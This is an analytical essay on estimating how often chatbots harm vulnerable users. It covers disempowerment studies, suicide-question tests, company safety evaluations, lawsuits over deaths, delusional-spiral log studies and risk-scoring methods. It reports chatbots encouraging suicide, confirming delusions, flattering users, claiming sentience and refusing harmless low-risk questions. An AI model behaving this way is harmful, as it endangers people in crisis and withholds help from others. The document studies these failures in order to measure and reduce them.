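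The factor of 1,000 is an assumption, but some failures are almost certainly much more common among vulnerable users. A chatbot can't endorse a user's suicide plan unless the user has one, and it can't confirm a delusion unless the user has expressed it. An outburst like the one Reddy received doesn't require either, so it could plausibly occur at the same rate for everyone. A deployer therefore needs a separate $k$ for each kind of severe output.

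### What ordinary conversations show

Sharma and colleagues offer evidence of both effects from ordinary traffic. They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025 for *disempowerment potential*, the potential for a conversation to lead users to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values. One Claude model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe".

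Severe potential for false beliefs, which includes confirming a delusion or inventing information, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns* puts the severe rate at about 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Few of these conversations may have endangered a life, so the rates can't replace the example product's 1 in 10 million. They do show that models sometimes confirm delusions in normal use, when no tester is trying to make them do so.

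The same model rated how vulnerable each user was at the time of the conversation, from stable to acute crisis. About 1 conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability, roughly twice the at-risk share in the example product. If that were the right share, and at-risk conversations failed a thousand times as often as others, 7.7 of the ten weekly severe outputs would occur in at-risk conversations, compared with 6 at the example's share.

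The share of conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose with vulnerability, which is the effect on the failure rate. Among those conversations, signs that the user had adopted a false belief or taken an action they regretted also became more common as vulnerability increased, which resembles the effect on the chance of harm. These signs were most strongly associated with two other factors, emotional attachment to the chatbot and treating it as an authority. A person who is not in crisis may therefore still be unusually likely to act on what a chatbot writes.

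Part of the correlation may come from the method, because one model rated both vulnerability and distortion from the same transcript, and a user who describes being persecuted supplies evidence for both. The ratings were within one level of human ratings in over 95% of cases, but on a four-level scale that allows considerable error. The results also fall far short of establishing a factor of 1,000. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and in under 1% of those about software. However, topic is a crude substitute for a user's state, and the rarest failures may be more concentrated than moderate ones.

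Users' ratings would not have revealed the problem. In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. Users gave lower ratings when they regretted an action, but someone who still believes a delusion has no reason to complain about the chatbot that confirmed it.

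### The same advice for different people

Traits matter more when the harm comes from advice that someone follows over weeks or months. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) studied such advice on health and personal finance. They collected 2,700 Reddit posts and used language models to turn the requests for advice among them into questions that anyone might ask. They then put 48 of these questions to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

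People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice wrote profiles of invented clients with low, medium and high vulnerability for each theme. Each profile contained 14 facts, such as income and debts. The highly vulnerable clients had several problems at once, for example a low income, a chronic illness and little social support.

Another model, OpenAI's o3, graded the answers from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe). The grades reflected how likely and how severe any harm would be, and whether the answer contained adequate safeguards. The model graded each answer twice, first for a generic user and then with a client's profile provided.

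The answers scored about 5, or "safe", for a generic user and 5 to 6 with the profile of a low-vulnerability client. With a medium-vulnerability profile, health answers fell to 4 while financial answers stayed about the same. With a high-vulnerability profile, scores fell to 3, or "somewhat unsafe", on both subjects and for all three models. The answers were identical each time, so a safety test that leaves out the user would have passed advice that the same grader considered somewhat unsafe for the most vulnerable clients.

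Users might supply the missing facts themselves, so a second experiment added one, three or five facts from the profile to each question. In one version, professionals ranked the facts by relevance to safe advice, and in the other, regular chatbot users ranked them by how likely they would be to mention each one. Scores for answers to highly vulnerable clients rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the score the grader gave without the profile.

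It made no significant difference whose ranking determined the added facts, because the rankings were similar. On average, the two lists shared 4.5 of their top five facts for each health theme and 3.75 for each finance theme. People apparently know what an adviser would need to hear, but telling the model improves its answer only partly. The models may use the facts poorly, or five facts may be too few, since the grader saw all 14. Kempermann and colleagues never gave the models the full profile, so their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

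The size of the gap depends on the grader, and no experts checked o3's scores. Models can grade such material well. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, clinicians and a model used the same detailed guide to score simulated conversations involving suicide risk, and the model's scores matched the clinicians' consensus in the vast majority of cases. But models can also grade leniently. The review *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment* includes a study in which three older models rated replies to suicidal people as more appropriate than specialists did.

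If the grading were equally lenient for every answer, all the scores would be higher but the gap would stay the same. It would be more serious if o3 gave any answer a lower score whenever the profile listed many debts and illnesses. Professionals could grade a sample with and without the profiles to check whether they find the same gap.

The scores also can't be used in the expected-harm formula, because a fall from 5 to 3 might mean that the chance of harm doubles or that it rises a hundredfold. And the study looked at lasting circumstances and single questions, so it doesn't show how much a crisis would add to the risk.

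### Repeated questions about suicide

Ryan McBain of the research institute RAND and colleagues tested whether chatbots become more careful as questions about suicide become more dangerous. Thirteen clinical psychologists and psychiatrists rated the risk of the questions, as McBain's team explained in Harvard Gazette's *How close are we to having chatbots officially offer counseling?* (2025). The team then asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions, at five levels of risk, 100 times each. The tests took place in October 2024, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT answered high risk questions about suicide, new study finds*, so the models are now old.

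The review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* found that ChatGPT and Claude always answered very low-risk questions directly, and that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all declined very high-risk ones. The chatbots were inconsistent on questions between these extremes. ChatGPT answered one high-risk question, about the lethality of poisons, all 100 times. Gemini generally declined even low-risk questions, which protects people in danger but also withholds harmless information from everyone else.

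Stamatis and colleagues repeated the test with three newer models. The table gives the average share of attempts that produced a direct answer.

| Clinicians' risk rating | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Medium | 61.9% | 68.7% | 66.1% |
| High | 33.6% | 78.8% | 56.2% |
| Very high | 0% | 13.7% | 0.2% |

The two later models answered high-risk questions more often than GPT-5 did. Nearly all of GPT-5.1's direct answers in the very-high group were to one question, which it answered 81% of the time. Averaging over questions hides such a weakness, as averaging over users does. By the rule of three, a question that gets no direct answer in 100 attempts could still get one up to 3% of the time.

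These percentages do not measure how often chatbots fail in at-risk conversations. The questions contained nothing about who was asking, and a direct answer may be fine for a student writing an essay. Petrova (2025), in *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds*, notes that the original study did not cover multi-turn conversations and that particular keywords may have triggered some refusals. If so, the same chatbots might miss a user who describes a plan without using those words.

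The choice of test can also completely change how safe a model appears. When Stamatis and colleagues repeated one published test, GPT-5.2 gave harmful content in response to 29% of requests about suicide and self-harm. It responded appropriately almost every time in two others, one made up of plainly unsafe requests and the other of attempts to talk the model out of its safety rules.

### The companies' own tests

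Three measures of OpenAI's October 2025 update of GPT-5 gave different results. On the company's deliberately hard conversations about suicide and self-harm, compliance rose from 77% to 91%, so failures fell by about 61%. Clinicians who graded 630 responses found 52% fewer undesired answers from the updated model than from GPT-4o, an older model. OpenAI estimated that such answers fell by 65% in real traffic.

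The measures differ more for psychosis and mania. Compliance on the hard test rose from 27% to 92%, which means 89% fewer failures, but clinicians who reviewed 677 responses found only 39% fewer undesired answers. The estimated reduction in real traffic was again 65%. Part of the difference comes from the baselines, because the clinicians compared the update with GPT-4o, while the other two figures compare it with the previous GPT-5. OpenAI also used the same written guides to train the model and to score it, which may have inflated the automated result. The clinicians' ratings are uncertain too, because they often disagreed with one another.

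OpenAI also built a set of long conversations that it expected to cause failures, and estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in them. This set contains different cases from the main self-harm test, so the higher score than the 91% on that test doesn't show that long conversations are safer.

Later models have not improved steadily. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 system card*, the safety report published with the model, gives the everyday version of GPT-5.1 a score of 88.3% on the mental health test, compared with 94.4% for the October model. OpenAI also tests its models in simulated conversations about self-harm, where a second model plays a difficult user and reacts to each reply. Among its everyday models, the share of messages within policy rose from 81.6% for GPT-5.3 to 96.7% for the June 2026 version of GPT-5.5. It then fell to 90.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the August replacement, according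 to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which means the share of messages that broke policy tripled from 3.3% to 9.9%. On the ordinary self-harm test, which scores only the final reply, the two models were nearly equal, at 93.7% and 93.4%.

OpenAI did not see more undesirable replies about self-harm when it tested the new model on live users, and it was still investigating why the two results differed. The simulated users may be unrealistic, but a live trial can also easily miss a change in the rarest failures. If a million of the example product's conversations went to a new model, about 1,500 would be at-risk. If 1 in 25,000 at-risk conversations failed, the trial would produce 0.06 severe outputs on average. Tripling the rate would raise the average to 0.18, and the most likely count would still be zero.

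The same system card includes tests based on a trait, age. Measured against the stricter standards OpenAI applies to users under 18, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 98.7% on self-harm but 80.8% on eating disorders. A single "teen safety" score would hide the weaker result, which matters most to young people with an eating disorder.

OpenAI also tested its next major model on conversations that as a whole can reveal that a user may intend self-harm or violence, though typically no single message does. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports significant gains on these tests. They reflect a user's changing state more closely than isolated questions do, although OpenAI again deliberately chose hard examples.

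Anthropic's tests show that a model's responses can depend on the product built around it. Anthropic's *Protecting well-being of users* describes tests in which Claude responds to single, invented messages about suicide and self-harm without its *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a deployer places before every conversation. When it released Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic reported that some responses to users discussing suicide and self-harm had become worse, and that changes to the system prompt on its own website had largely fixed this and other problems. Deployers that rent the model and write their own system prompts don't automatically get those changes.

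Problems in newer Claude models also vary with the kind of conversation. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 tended to give longer and more detailed replies than desirable in some conversations about reducing the harm from a dangerous activity. In September 2026 tests, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models did, but performed about the same as Mythos 5 over several turns. Those tests covered many kinds of harmful requests, so the results don't measure how the model treats suicidal users in particular.

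### An audit of real conversations

Hard tests help a developer compare models, but only real conversations can show how often people in danger receive a bad reply. Stamatis and colleagues examined 20,000 randomly chosen conversations with Ash, half from September 2025 and half from December. Most of the researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash.

A language model flagged 800 conversations that might involve suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Ash's separate safety classifier had already detected 456 of them. Clinicians read the other 344 and confirmed a risk in 80. In 77 of those, the chatbot had provided crisis contacts itself. The other three involved self-harm without suicidal intent. In every case of suicide risk the clinicians found, the user had received crisis contacts.

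This is reassuring only about missing referrals to help. A reply that offered a crisis line and also encouraged the user to die would have counted as a success. The clinicians also saw only the conversations that the first model had flagged, so the chatbot may have failed more than three times. The researchers required flags from three of four runs of that model for the December conversations, up from one of four for September, which made it easier for a risky conversation to escape review.

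The sample is also small for measuring a rare failure. Even if all 536 conversations with a detected or confirmed risk had involved suicide, finding no misses among them would only show that the miss rate is below about 1 in 180. Showing that severe outputs occur in fewer than 1 in 25,000 at-risk conversations would take 75,000 at-risk conversations with no severe output. Ash would need about 2.8 million conversations in total to collect that many at-risk conversations. The deployer of the example product could collect them in half a week, if it can recognise them.

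## What the chatbot self-harm cases show

The audit of Ash examined ordinary conversations for harm, whereas litigants, journalists and support groups start with a person who came to harm and search that person's conversations for a cause. Their cases reveal much more about how a chatbot might contribute to a death, but the evidence varies in strength. A chat log shows what the user and the chatbot wrote, while a complaint gives one side's account, with quotations chosen by its lawyers. Courts and inquiries make findings after weighing the evidence, but few of these cases have reached that stage.

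### Five cases

In March 2023 the Belgian newspaper La Libre reported the death of a man in his thirties, whom it called Pierre. For six weeks he had talked about climate change with Eliza, a character on the companion app Chai. His widow found the conversations after his death, and the published excerpts include messages from Eliza saying that he loved Eliza more than his wife and that they would live together in paradise. His widow believed he would still be alive without the chatbot, though she also said he had been severely anxious about the climate before he came to depend on it. Chai's developer responded by adding a notice that directed users to help when they mentioned suicide. The public account is based on the widow's statements and the excerpts she shared.

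Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died in February 2024 after about ten months on Character.AI, where he mostly talked to a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character. Screenshots in his mother's complaint show the chatbot telling him in one exchange not to hurt himself. In the last exchange, he asked the chatbot what would happen if he came home to it right away, and it urged him to do so. That reply would look like ordinary romantic role-play to someone who had seen nothing else.

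Character.AI expressed sorrow, added safety features, and later stopped offering open-ended chats to users under 18. In court it argued that the chatbot's output was protected speech. Judge Anne Conway let most of the mother's claims proceed, according to *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech*. She did not rule on whether the chatbot had contributed to the death.

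In the case of the companion app Nomi, the message was blunter and no one was hurt. MIT Technology Review reported in February 2025 that a Nomi character had told Al Nowatzki, a man in Minnesota, to kill himself and had suggested how. Nowatzki was not suicidal. He was testing how far the character would go, and he kept screenshots. When he complained, the company replied that it did not want to censor the character's language and thoughts. He then set up a second character, which also encouraged him to die and later repeated the message unprompted. The output is unusually well documented, but the chance that it would harm him was close to zero.

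Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died in April 2025 after using ChatGPT for about seven months, at first for schoolwork. In their complaint, his parents count 213 mentions of suicide in his messages and 1,275 in ChatGPT's. They allege that OpenAI's software flagged 377 messages for self-harm and that nobody intervened. They also quote a reply in which ChatGPT discouraged him from leaving a sign of his intentions where his family might see it.

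OpenAI answered in November 2025 that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said he had told the chatbot about recurring suicidal thoughts that began several years before he first used it. It called the death a tragedy and maintained that it "was not caused by ChatGPT".

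Both sides' figures could be correct. If the chatbot gave each of 100 referrals in reply to a separate mention of suicide, it gave one for a little under half of Raine's 213 mentions. Like the Ash audit, a count of referrals leaves out what else the chatbot wrote. Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts are another possible explanation for his death, but they also made him one of the users a bad reply would endanger most.

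Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died in April 2026. His father's lawsuit, described in The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor after Mathias mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius, then introduced dark existential ideas without being asked. In late March he began expressing suicidal thoughts and asked whether he should kill himself. According to the suit, ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone, and it romanticised the deaths of ancient philosophers. In April he said he wanted to schedule posts to appear after his death, and ChatGPT allegedly helped him.

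Habib's lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) say that he had no history of mental health problems and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause, which makes his case look different from Raine's. But teenagers often hide distress from their families, so the lack of a known history is weaker evidence than a documented good state of mind. Habib died about six months after OpenAI's October 2025 update. One death doesn't contradict the company's estimate of the improvement, since OpenAI claimed only that inadequate replies about self-harm had become rarer.

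### The litigation in December 2026

Lawsuits against OpenAI have multiplied since Raine's parents sued in August 2025. On 3 February 2026, a Superior Court of California judge granted a request to manage twelve of them jointly (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). OpenAI supported the request, and Raine's father opposed it. By 1 December the group had grown to 33 suits before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal. Most allege product liability, negligence and wrongful death. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would exempt it from the stricter rules for products.

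The number of suits does not equal the number of deaths. Of the seven sets of plaintiffs who asked for the coordination, four were suing over someone who had died and three had survived. The plaintiff in Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* also survived. He alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. A single event can also lead to two suits. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT had fed his delusions, and the family sued in state court for her estate and in federal court for his. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that a federal judge refused in April to dismiss the federal suit on the basis of the state one.

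State governments have also sued. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 and that eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October: those of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. The eight states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims, especially to parents, and cite suicides, violence and dangerous medical advice as examples of the harm. A state could perhaps win such a case without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death.

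Character.AI and Google, which Setzer's mother had also sued, agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and several others from families in Colorado, New York and Texas. They did not publish the terms. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) describes the settlement as part of a wider campaign that copies the litigation against social media companies. Without a trial, no jury will compare the chatbot's part in Setzer's death with other possible causes, which makes the risk harder to estimate.

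### One sentence or many weeks

A chatbot explicitly told Nowatzki to die, as Gemini told Reddy. In each of the four deaths, by contrast, the family describes weeks or months in which the chatbot mostly agreed with the user, became a confidant and responded weakly to clear warnings. Secrecy is prominent only in Raine's case.

The plaintiffs who asked the California court to coordinate their cases allege that the product's design made users dependent. They cite its memory for intimate details, human-like manner, flattery and constant availability. This legal theory probably affects which cases reach court, because a lawyer who wants to prove a design defect will prefer a case with months of damaging messages to one with a single bizarre reply. Long involvement with a chatbot may therefore be more common among lawsuits than among all the deaths to which a chatbot contributed.

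Even so, these cases show a weakness in counting severe outputs. The definition used so far covers a series of responses within one conversation, but the families describe harm spread over many. For example, in KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, Habib's father said that "eudaimonia" (the Greek philosophers' word for a life lived well) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. A reviewer who read any one of those messages would have had no reason to flag it.

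Suppose that one in 10,000 of the example product's minor failures belongs to a harmful series of 20 conversations with the same user. The product has 2,000,000 minor failures a week, so 200 would belong to such series, enough for ten series. There would then be as many harmful series as severe outputs, but the measured rate of severe outputs would still be 1 in 10 million.

The expected-harm formula has the same flaw if the deployer applies it to one conversation at a time. The deployer would add up 20 small harms, even though the twentieth agreeable reply may be dangerous only because of the nineteen before it. To avoid this, the deployer can measure the share of users whose exchanges over, say, three months were harmful when taken together. That requires keeping and linking the conversations of people in distress, which many users would not want.

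A chatbot that answers most suicidal messages well can still be likely to give a bad answer to someone who sends many of them. If it answers 95% of these messages well and its errors are independent, a user who sends one has a 5% chance of a bad answer, while a user who sends 50 has a 92% chance of at least one. Raine allegedly sent more than 200.

### Chat logs from users who reported harm

Complete chat logs show how rare the worst messages are, unlike complaints, which quote selected messages. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, obtained logs from 19 people who had reported psychological harm from chatbots or whose relatives had reported it. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Some participants answered a survey, others came through the Human Line Project, a support group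 for people harmed by chatbots, and journalists referred a few. The researchers excluded logs that showed no evidence of delusions.

After reading samples, the researchers defined 28 kinds of message, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts or a chatbot claiming to be conscious. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then labelled every message. On a test set of 560 messages, its labels matched those of most human raters 77.9% of the time. For the most sensitive labels, two researchers checked every message the model had marked, and confirmed 69 of the 81 it had labelled as expressing suicidal thoughts.

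| Kind of message | How common |
|---|---|
| Chatbot attributes grand significance to the user or the conversation | 37.5% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot presents itself as sentient | 21.2% of chatbot messages |
| User shows delusional thinking | 15.5% of user messages |
| User expresses suicidal or self-harming thoughts | 0.03% of user messages (69) |
| Chatbot encourages or assists self-harm soon afterwards | about 0.004% of chatbot messages (about 7) |

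The chatbot discouraged self-harm or referred the user to help after 56.4% of the 69 suicidal messages, and encouraged or assisted self-harm after 9.9%. That 9.9% is about seven occasions, or 1 in 25,000 chatbot messages. The users were selected because their chatbot use had gone badly, and one of them died while messaging the chatbot. Even so, a tester who drew 1,000 chatbot messages at random from their logs would have a 96% chance of missing all seven. The same sample would contain hundreds of instances of flattery and claims of sentience.

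The study can't show that the flattery caused the harm, because it has no comparison group, and GPT-4o may have flattered millions of unharmed users just as much. The 9.9% is also imprecise. Even if the 69 messages were independent, the true figure could be anywhere from about 5% to 20% by chance alone, and they probably aren't independent, since they come from at most 19 people.

Conversations went on for more than twice as long after a romantic message, whether the user or the chatbot had written it. The chatbot's affection may have kept people talking, or people who were already attached may have both invited the affection and stayed longer.

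*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested experimentally how conversation history affects a chatbot's replies. It took 589 stretches of conversation from 18 participants in the same collection and had newer models write the next reply in each, varying how much earlier conversation the models received while keeping the user's latest message the same. With 350 additional earlier messages, the rate at which models failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. A test that presents the same message without its history will therefore overstate how safe a model's replies are in long conversations.

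The newer models generally did better than the chatbots in the original logs. GPT-5.4 assisted harm in fewer than 1% of scored replies, compared with 11.7% in the originals, although one version of Grok 4.20 did so in 11.6%. Part of any improvement comes from how the researchers chose the conversations. They picked ones with harmful replies, so even the same model would tend to do better on a second run. When they ran GPT-4o again on the same material, its rate was only 6.7%.

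A larger collection of reports has less detail about each person. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports submitted to the Human Line Project's website between August 2025 and February 2026. Of these, 95 came from users and 90 from relatives, partners and others close to them. Two raters with clinical experience coded each report, and a third settled disagreements. The raters found clear signs of delusions in 102 reports, and in 50 of those the chatbot had endorsed the beliefs. Eleven reports mentioned suicidal thoughts and four described a suicide.

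The median length of use was 12 months among the 64 people for whom it was known, which is consistent with long involvement. The reports are less useful for judging whether the chatbot made healthy people ill. Raters suspected a new mental illness in 44.9% of cases but agreed only weakly with one another on this. Of the users who reported their own case, 54.7% had a psychiatric diagnosis, compared with 8.9% of those whose relatives reported, but the relatives' form did not ask about diagnoses.

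These studies draw on overlapping sources. The Human Line Project supplied all of the 185 reports and some of the 19 logs, and the experiment's 18 participants come from the same set of logs. Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, interviewed nine users about similar experiences, probably including some of the same people. Agreement between the studies is therefore weak evidence that the pattern is general. It may instead reflect the kind of people who find a support group for delusions linked to chatbots.

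### Suicides expected without any chatbot effect

The World Health Organization puts the worldwide suicide rate at about 9 per 100,000 people a year. If a billion people used chatbots, and chatbots had no effect whatever on suicide, the expected number of suicides among them would be

$$1{,}000{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{9}{100{,}000} = 90{,}000 \text{ a year}$$

or nearly 250 a day. At the American rate of about 14 per 100,000, it would be 140,000. Chatbot users differ from both populations in age, sex and country, so the right figure could lie outside this range.

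Many of these people would have used a chatbot in their last days simply because they used one every week. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of the 90,000 had mentioned suicide to a chatbot, and that a tenth of those had received a bad reply that made no difference to what they did. Families could then find 450 disturbing logs a year even if chatbots had caused none of the deaths. The 33 California suits are far fewer, even though they accumulated over more than a year and include survivors.

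The low number of suits isn't reassuring either. If chatbots raised the suicide rate among their users by 1%, they would cause 900 deaths a year. Most families would never see the conversations, and only some of those who did would sue, so 33 suits would be no more surprising than if chatbots caused no extra deaths.

Total deaths are too uncertain to settle the matter. Random variation would move an annual total of 90,000 by about 600 in either direction, and using the American rate instead of the worldwide one changes the expected total by 50,000. The problem is worse for the example product, whose 50 million users would have about 4,500 suicides a year without any chatbot effect, give or take about 130 from random variation. On the invented rates used earlier, severe outputs would add about three deaths even if they were a thousand times as common in at-risk conversations.

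Comparing suicide rates between people who discuss suicide with a chatbot and people who don't would also mislead. The first group would have a higher rate even if every reply were perfect, because suicidal people are more likely to raise the subject. Total suicides could also stay the same or fall even if bad replies caused some deaths, because good replies might prevent as many or more.

### What a single case can establish

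A chat log can prove what a particular chatbot told someone who had just disclosed suicidal thoughts. It can also reveal mechanisms a test designer might not have thought of, such as a philosophical discussion that slowly turns towards death.

The cases also help show what a company could have foreseen. After the Belgian reports of 2023, companion app operators had public warning that a character might encourage a despairing user to self-harm. Since OpenAI published its estimates of at-risk users in October 2025, large deployers cannot easily treat such users as unexpected.

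Each authentic log also raises the minimum count of severe outputs that reached people in danger. It raises the minimum count of deaths caused by chatbots only if there is good reason to think the person would otherwise have lived, and people who have read the full record can reasonably disagree about that. Habib wrote on the back of a painting that "the flourishing mind" suffers in the presence of man, and ChatGPT had repeatedly used the word "flourishing" with him. This suggests that the conversations influenced his thinking, although he could also have got the idea from the Stoic philosophy he was reading about. It doesn't show whether he would have died without the conversations.

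### Under-reporting and publicity

A death usually becomes a known case only if someone can unlock the person's device, finds conversations the user has not deleted, recognises their importance and is willing to make them public. People close to the deceased submitted the reports of all four suicides in the Human Line Project's records. Habib's family waited three months for information while Lebanese security forces examined his devices. The record is likely to miss people who lived alone or whose relatives are ashamed of a suicide. It is also likely to miss people in countries where no lawyers are looking for clients to sue the service they used.

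Publicity has the opposite effect, because news of one case leads other families to search for conversations and gives them an explanation to consider. It also affects which cases become known. Setzer, Raine and Habib were 14, 16 and 15, but only 13 of the 185 people in the reports that Morrin and colleagues studied were under 18, and the median age was 35. A deployer that designed safeguards around the famous cases would focus on teenagers and might neglect the adults who make up most of the known reports.

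Timing is hard to interpret for the same reason. In most of the 86 dated reports, the harm began between April and September 2025. OpenAI acknowledged in April that an update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and it extended ChatGPT's memory across conversations the same month. Either change could have produced more cases. But use was also growing, and the Human Line Project's form opened that August, when people remembered recent events best.

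### Measuring the effect

The best way to measure whether a safeguard prevents deaths would be to randomise who gets it first. A deployer that already intends to release an improved model could give it to a randomly chosen half of its users a few months early, then compare deaths and hospital-treated suicide attempts in the two groups. Nobody would receive a model the company believed to be worse than the existing one. Randomisation would balance the groups on age, illness, loneliness and other traits, including ones the company doesn't know about.

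The obstacle is size. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two annual rates $r_1$ and $r_2$ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,(r_1 + r_2)}{(r_1 - r_2)^2}$$

people followed for a year. If suicides fall from 9.9 to 9 per 100,000, that is about 18 million people per group. Attempts are perhaps 20 times as common as deaths, so using them instead reduces the requirement to about 900,000, provided that the safeguard reduces both by the same proportion.

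Following only users who have already had an at-risk conversation would help even more. If, hypothetically, 1% of them died within a year, about 165,000 people per group would be enough to detect a 10% difference. OpenAI would see that many in less than a week. The company would have to identify these users before assigning them a model version, because a new model might change how many people disclose suicidal thoughts.

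A trial comparing two versions of a chatbot would also need to link accounts to death and hospital records, which most users have never agreed to and many countries restrict. An independent body could hold the linked data and give the company only the totals. Because the trial would only compare the two versions, it couldn't show how many people would have died if they had used no chatbot.

For that broader question, researchers would have to rely on weaker designs. One is to compare how many harmful exchanges people had in the week before a suicide attempt with how many the same people had in earlier weeks. This removes the influence of lasting traits, but a worsening crisis can increase both the harmful exchanges and the risk of an attempt. Another is to compare people who attempted suicide with equally suicidal users who did not, using both groups' complete logs, which the companies hold.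 Researchers can't find the second group through support groups or lawsuits, because people who came to no harm have no reason to contact a support group or sue.

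## Assigning weights to harms of different severity

Even a deployer that knew exactly how many deaths its severe outputs caused would need a harm weight to compare them with millions of minor failures. Engineers, hospitals and transport regulators have several schemes for grading harm. Many of these only rank harms, which is enough to decide what to discuss first. But a deployer needs a ratio between the severities of two harms to decide how many needless refusals to accept for each severe output prevented.

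### Risk matrices

A *risk matrix* is a grid with levels of likelihood along one side and levels of severity along the other. Each cell has a label, such as "medium" or "high", and managers deal with the risks in the highest-labelled cells first. Kempermann and colleagues had their automated grader use a risk matrix as a step towards its safety scores.

Frequency and severity labels can put risks in the wrong order. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, repeats an example by the risk analyst Tony Cox about two fuel leaks. The first spills an ounce five times an hour, and the second spills 10 pounds once a week. Under an American military standard, both would arguably get the top frequency rating, but an ounce counts as a negligible hazard and 10 pounds as a marginal or even critical one. The second leak therefore ranks higher, even though the first loses 52.5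 pounds a week, more than five times as much.

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that a typical risk matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Matrices may lead to worse decisions than choosing at random when the more severe hazards are also the rarer ones.

For example, suppose frequency and severity both run from 0 to 1, the true risk is their product, and a matrix counts a frequency or severity above 0.5 as "high". A failure with a frequency of 0.1 and a severity of 0.65 is high only on severity, so it gets the label "medium", although its risk is 0.065. A failure with 0.375 on both gets "low", although its risk is 0.14. If frequency and severity always add up to 0.75, as they do for these two failures, every "medium" failure has a lower risk than every "low" one.

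Chatbot failures follow the same general pattern, with severe failures rarer than mild ones. They may not fall exactly on that line, so a risk matrix won't always reverse their order, but a deployer has little reason to trust its ranking.

### Multiplying scores

*Failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA) replaces the labels with numbers. The aerospace and car industries use it widely, and hospitals adopted it in the early 1990s. A team lists the ways a process can fail and scores each one, usually from 1 to 10, for how severe it is, how likely it is and how hard it is to detect. The team then multiplies the three scores to get a *risk priority number* between 1 and 1,000.

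These scores are *ordinal*, meaning they show which of two levels is higher but not by how much. A severity of 8 is worse than a 4, but multiplying the scores treats it as twice as bad, which nobody has established.

A simpler analysis might rate severity and occurrence from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. A failure with the highest severity and the lowest occurrence would score 5 × 1 = 5, ranking below one with middling severity and the second-lowest occurrence, which would score 3 × 2 = 6. If the severity levels are instead numbered 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, one of the options Krisper lists, the scores become 16 and 8, and the ranking reverses. Both numberings keep the levels in the same order, so an ordinal scale gives no reason to prefer either.

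Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, point out that the product of three 10-point scores can take only 120 different values, and that some of these values each arise in 24 ways. A team assessing the example product might give severe outputs 10 for severity, 1 for occurrence and 6 for detection, and minor failures 2, 6 and 5. Both would then score 60, which is one of the values that arise in 24 ways. Adding one point to the minor failures' severity would raise their score to 90, while adding one point to their occurrence would raise it only to 70.

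The occurrence scale also doesn't go nearly low enough for rare outputs. In *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), which applies FMEA to radiotherapy, the lowest rank corresponds to a frequency of 0.01%. On that scale, the example product's severe outputs could rise from 10 a week to 10,000 without changing their score.

Krisper also objects to the detection score, because being able to detect a hazard doesn't make it less severe. For a chatbot, how much detection helps depends on when it happens. A filter that catches a reply before the user sees it prevents harm, while a reviewer who finds the reply a week later can only help future users.

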